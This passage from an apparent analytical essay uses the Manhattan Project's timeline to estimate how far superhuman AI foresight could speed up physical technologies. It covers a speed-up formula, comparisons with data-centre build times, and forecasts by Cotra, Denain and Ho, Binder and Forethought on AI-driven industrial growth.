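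The time from commitment to first building work on a reactor was between 8 and 12 months in Britain, the Soviet Union, wartime America and at Savannah River. In the answers-believed timetable this stage takes 7 months, made up of 1.5 to bring builders to Hanford and the 5.5 they actually spent there before breaking ground for the reactor. That is slightly faster than any of the four cases, but believable for a country at war that already knew what to build. With priority, the stage takes only 4.5 months, which is much harder to believe.

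Building times vary too much to suggest a natural minimum. AV-1 took 18 months from decision to operation, which lends some support to the answers-believed timetable, which allows 20 months from the adviser's arrival. With priority, the reactor would be ready in 13.5 months. None of these later projects came close to that, but none combined American industry with wartime urgency.

The waiting times agree best because they depend on physics. Reactor A's first slugs spent about 100 days in the reactor and held about 100 grams of plutonium per tonne. The slower American case allows 60 days for about 109 grams, but its reactor ran at higher power per tonne and its slugs came only from the middle. The Soviet cooling time of 30 to 40 days also matches Hanford's 35.

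The least secure part of the shortened timetable is therefore the chemistry and metalworking after the slugs have cooled. The timetable assumes that the project believes the answers, and it allows about 5.5 months from starting the reactor to finishing a core. The Soviets and the British both took much longer. Their separation plants opened late, a delay that Hanford avoided, but the Soviet chemists and metalworkers also took eight months to make a core after their plant had opened. If the Americans had needed even half as long for that work, the first core would have come about two months later than the timetable's mid-October 1944.

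## What the case shows about superhuman design and physical plant

Perfect answers, believed at once, would have brought the first bomb forward by about nine months out of 34.5, a small gain for a project with so many hard scientific questions. This suggests that physical plant could also hold back very capable AI. An AI might design a new technology in an afternoon, but the factories could still take years to build.

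### The limit on the speed-up

Suppose that thinking takes up a share p of a project's critical path, and that building and waiting take up the rest. "Thinking" here means all the finding out and deciding that correct answers would remove. If thinking becomes instant and nothing else changes, a project that took T months now takes (1 − p)T, and the speed-up ratio is

T ÷ [(1 − p)T] = 1 ÷ (1 − p).

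If thinking becomes k times faster but not instant, the ratio is

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/k).

For the bomb project with answers believed, p is 9 ÷ 34.5, or 0.26, so the limit is 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.4.

| Share of the critical path that is thinking (p) | Ratio if thinking is ten times faster | Ratio if thinking is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 |
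| 0.99 | 9.2 | 100 |

An adviser who thought ten times as fast as the project's scientists would have saved about eight months, compared with nine for one who knew everything. Perfect knowledge is worth much more than fast thinking only when thinking takes up most of a project's time.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, presents a thought experiment in which the century after 1925 runs at ten times its real speed. In it, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Faster thinking alone could have produced that schedule only if thinking had filled at least 90 per cent of the project's time. Forethought expects acceleration to be less even, with mathematics and computer science speeding up far more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

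The formula is too strict because it treats everything except thinking as fixed. Building the reactor takes 18.5 of the 25.5 months that remain when people believe the adviser, and physics and chemistry do not fix that time. The next table shows what would have happened if the builders had also worked faster.

| Time to build the reactor (months) | First core (months) | Speed-up ratio |
|---|---|---|
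| 18.5, as it was | 25.5 | 1.4 |
| Half as long | 16 | 2.1 |
| A tenth as long | 9 | 3.9 |
| No time at all | 7 | 4.9 |

The lower rows are unrealistic for the 1940s, because they assume that uranium metal, the separation plant and the implosion design would all have kept pace. But they show that the disagreement is over whether a superhuman AI could build much faster or avoid most of the building. The bomb project is a good guide to what such an AI could do only if the AI could do neither.

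### The debate about AI and new technology

Some forecasters expect building to be a minor obstacle. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, argues that a vast population of superhuman AIs would invent things radically faster than people can. Cotra thinks they would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light within a year or two. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Cotra said that people's views on the dangers of AI depend strongly on how much they expect it to speed up science and technology, and that experts' expectations differ by a factor of 1,000.

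Denain and Ho replied in July 2026 in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The essay gives only their own views. They find it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research. They are less sure about the next step in Cotra's argument, that the main thing delaying these technologies is a shortage of extremely able workers. Whether that is true depends on how hard each technology is to develop, and they think almost nobody is working this out.

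Denain and Ho want researchers to choose one technology and define it precisely, then state how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and estimate how long development would take. The shortened timetable for the bomb is a similar historical exercise, with one core as the technology and a single all-knowing adviser in place of the AIs.

Denain and Ho argue that such estimates are not hopeless, even though the future is uncertain. They cite Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. But they admit that they picked their successes, and Tsiolkovsky showed only that something was possible, which is easier than predicting when it will happen. In 1942, well-informed people who agreed that a bomb was possible still gave dates for it that were more than a year apart.

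Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Denain and Ho reply that a weaker AI sets a minimum for what a superintelligence could do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build something within a few years, then a billion cleverer ones could too. But a weaker agent's limits do not set a maximum. The adviser of 1942 answers only the questions that the project faced, and a cleverer agent might have asked different ones.

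*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more optimistic than the bomb's history would suggest. It concludes that AI will more likely than not produce a century of technological progress in a decade, even though experiments and equipment will slow it down. With so much AI thinking available, researchers could plan every experiment extremely carefully and often use simulations instead. Progress in fields that need few experiments could also make up for fields that stall.

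The paper estimates that a thousandfold increase in research effort would be more than enough, and raises this to ten thousandfold to allow for experiments and equipment. That allowance is reasonable for technology as a whole, but it would not work for a single technology like the bomb. With p at 0.26, a thousandfold increase in the speed of thinking already gives practically the whole gain, and another factor of ten adds almost nothing. The average across all fields is therefore not a reliable guide to when a particular machine will exist.

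### Choosing a route that needs less plant

A superhuman designer would not have to copy what Groves did. With a good centrifuge design, for example, the bomb might have taken 20 months in the fast case, a ratio of 1.7. People later came up with such a design themselves, and there may be better ideas that nobody has had yet.

Even so, every route to a bomb needed kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium. A clever design could reduce that amount but not eliminate it. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion of the bomb as a comparison for AI, one commenter calls refining this material the biggest bottleneck in developing the weapon.

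Other technologies leave the designer more freedom. Denain and Ho know of only one public estimate of the kind they want, which is for a solar power system designed by Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder asks how quickly the system could reproduce itself if robots did the work. The panels are thin plastic films that robots roll out over the ground and staple down. Most of the material in an ordinary panel is there to make it durable, and these films do without it, so they last one year instead of the usual 25.

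A version that stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres would take about ten days to produce as much energy as was used to make it. After adding the energy needed to build the factories and the construction delays, Binder finds that the whole system could double in about 16 days. Most of the factories would take two or three weeks to build. The hottest ones, such as aluminium smelting cells, would take up to five weeks because their linings crack if they warm up too quickly.

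Binder's system could grow this fast because it consists of many small units that each start producing as soon as they are finished. He leaves out nuclear power because its large plants take too long to build. A designer can therefore get energy without building anything like Hanford, but making plutonium still requires such a plant.

The estimate is also a limit on growth, not a forecast. It allows for decades of engineering advances and relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. An AI model estimated the construction times, and no one has tested them. Binder adds that robots and computer chips need much longer supply chains than solar panels and might slow everything else down.

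### Planning the building work

Knowing how to run a building site would also have been valuable, but foresight about the bomb did not include it. A good planner might, for example, have persuaded more of Hanford's workers to stay.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, before there are many robots. In this estimate, individual workers might become twice as productive, organisations might become three times as productive, and the number of people doing manual work might double because AI had taken over their office jobs.

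Hanford could hardly have gained that much. The threefold figure comes from comparing the best firms with the average, and DuPont was already one of the most capable companies in the country. Wartime America also had no large reserve of idle office workers. That leaves the doubling in individual productivity. If it had halved the building time, the ratio would have been about 2.1.

The race to build AI data centres shows how fast people with plenty of money and a strong motive can build today. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date the work. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* covers a site in Texas where OpenAI runs its models, and *Colossus 2* covers one in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI built.

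| Plant | Work began | First operation | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| B Reactor, Hanford | 27 August 1943 | 26 September 1944 | 13 |
| Stargate Abilene, first building | 31 May 2024 | About 26 September 2025 | 16 |
| Colossus 2, first group of chips | 28 February 2025 | About 19 October 2025 | 7.5 |

The first building at Abilene took three months longer than B Reactor, even though the companies already knew how to build a data centre. A data centre is very different from a reactor, and the builders in Texas did not have the backing of a country at war. Still, eighty years of better tools and designs have not made a large, urgent building project a matter of weeks. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation just for installing and connecting the equipment.

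Colossus 2 took less than half as long as Abilene. Its builders started beside an existing building and installed their own gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi to get power quickly. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites a similar estimate from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, of six months for Colossus 2 and about 15 for rival projects. So a better plan can perhaps halve the time, though Colossus 2's time excludes the months someone else had already spent putting up the existing building.

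Later stages slipped at both sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) projected that Colossus 2 would reach a gigawatt of total power in February 2026 and Abilene in July. Based on Epoch AI's later estimates, each seems to have reached it two to four months late. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists financing, equipment and local opposition as difficulties for OpenAI's other sites. Better planning would help with equipment, but it would not necessarily overcome local opposition.

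### Replacing the workers

Hanford was mainly short of workers, and robots could remove that limit. Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI able to do all human mental work could also control robots. A $30,000 robot working day and night in place of workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

Binder used government records of what 402 American industries buy from one another to calculate how fast they could expand if machines did all the work. Output could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays, without any new technology. Forethought reaches a similar figure by comparing the value of factories with what they produce. It expects the number of robots to double in roughly a year at first, and eventually in days or weeks.

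Somebody has to build the first robots, though, with few machine tools. Binder expects total output to take several years to double once the AI exists. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. In the meantime, investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, and more people might work in factories than before. A large project in those first years would face shortages much like Groves's and need priority to get around them, but one that began ten years later probably wouldn't.

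Cotra's year or two falls within this early period. Binder's figures don't refute Cotra, because they leave out the new inventions on which Cotra's argument is based. But for Cotra to be right, the AIs would have to find technologies that need little plant and make them largely with existing equipment.

According to a comment posted with Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026), Binder shows that such rapid growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This criticism seems fair. Doubling every year requires the economy to reinvest everything it makes. If it reinvested half, doubling would take 20 months, and governments might ban the robots altogether. Binder thinks a ban could not last, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours.

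Binder also uses the same arithmetic as the speed-up limit, but draws a more hopeful conclusion from it. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20 times before it needed more workers, because the people who used to do the other 19 tasks could move to that one. But adding people doesn't shorten some kinds of waiting, such as the time a slug takes to cool.

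### Programmes with more thinking to remove

The Manhattan Project pursued several methods at once, which already gave it much of the benefit of foresight. An ordinary programme can't afford to do that, so thinking takes up more of its critical path and correct answers would save it more time.

The years before 1942 suggest how large the difference could be. According to Ord, the United States spent over a hundred times as much in the last three years of the work as in the three before. For two of those earlier years, American scientists did not consider a fast-neutron bomb, until the British told them that a slow-neutron bomb would not work.

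The bomb took about 78 months from the discovery of fission. With an adviser who arrived in January 1942 and whom everyone believed, it would have taken 28 months from that date. If those 28 months had begun with the discovery of fission, the ratio would have been 78 ÷ 28, or 2.8, and p would have been 0.64. That estimate is too generous, since no peacetime government would have provided wartime levels of funding because of a new discovery in physics. But it shows that a crash programme gives a low value for p, and that a ratio of 1.4 is a poor estimate for programmes in general.

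### Tools, materials and trust

Even the best route depends on the tools and materials of its time. The adviser in 1942 would have had to wait for uranium metal even with full priority. Binder met a similar limit in designing an imaginary robot-run economy. Silicon carbide, the best material for the power switches, grows too slowly, so the design uses ordinary silicon, which makes the transformer core 2.7 times heavier.

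Thinking may also take time. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a huge number of AI researchers would be useful only if something could divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

Trust mattered even more in the bomb project, where the adviser saves three months without it instead of nine. It is unclear how much trouble AI would have being trusted. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the view that worries about safety could delay the use of advanced AI for decades. An AI that engineers already used every day would also have a track record, which the adviser of 1942 did not. But a good record in writing software would be weak evidence that the AI could design a new kind of reactor, and the owners of an expensive plant would probably still want to build a smaller one first.

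They could avoid these delays by letting the AI run the whole project, since it would no longer have to persuade anyone, but that would take far more trust than accepting a design drawing from it.

### Which programmes resemble the bomb project

A programme resembles the bomb project if it needs scarce materials, physical processes that nobody can speed up, or a large plant that produces nothing until it is nearly complete. Nuclear power stations and most large factories for complicated products fit this description. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* names particle physics and drug development as fields where progress would speed up less. A drug trial that must follow patients for two years is much like a uranium slug in a reactor, because knowing the result in advance does not shorten the wait for anyone who needs proof.

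Binder's solar system also needs factories, but they are small and quick to replicate. A better design there reduces the construction needed as well as the thinking, so the bomb project's ratio is weak evidence about it.

Software resembles the bomb project least. Developers can test most changes within minutes or hours and copy a working program at almost no cost. For this reason, one commenter in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* rejects the bomb as a comparison for AI risk, noting that the United States invented it in 1945 but could not mass-produce it until after 1950. Another replies that an AI would still have to act on the physical world to do serious harm, and a third says it could do plenty of harm through electronic systems.

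AI belongs partly in each group. Forethought points out that a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, whereas a perfect design for a humanoid robot would take years to turn into millions of robots. Better algorithms can therefore spread almost at once. Adding computing power takes longer because it requires chips, electricity and buildings, and the first part of a large new data centre has recently taken about eight to sixteen months.
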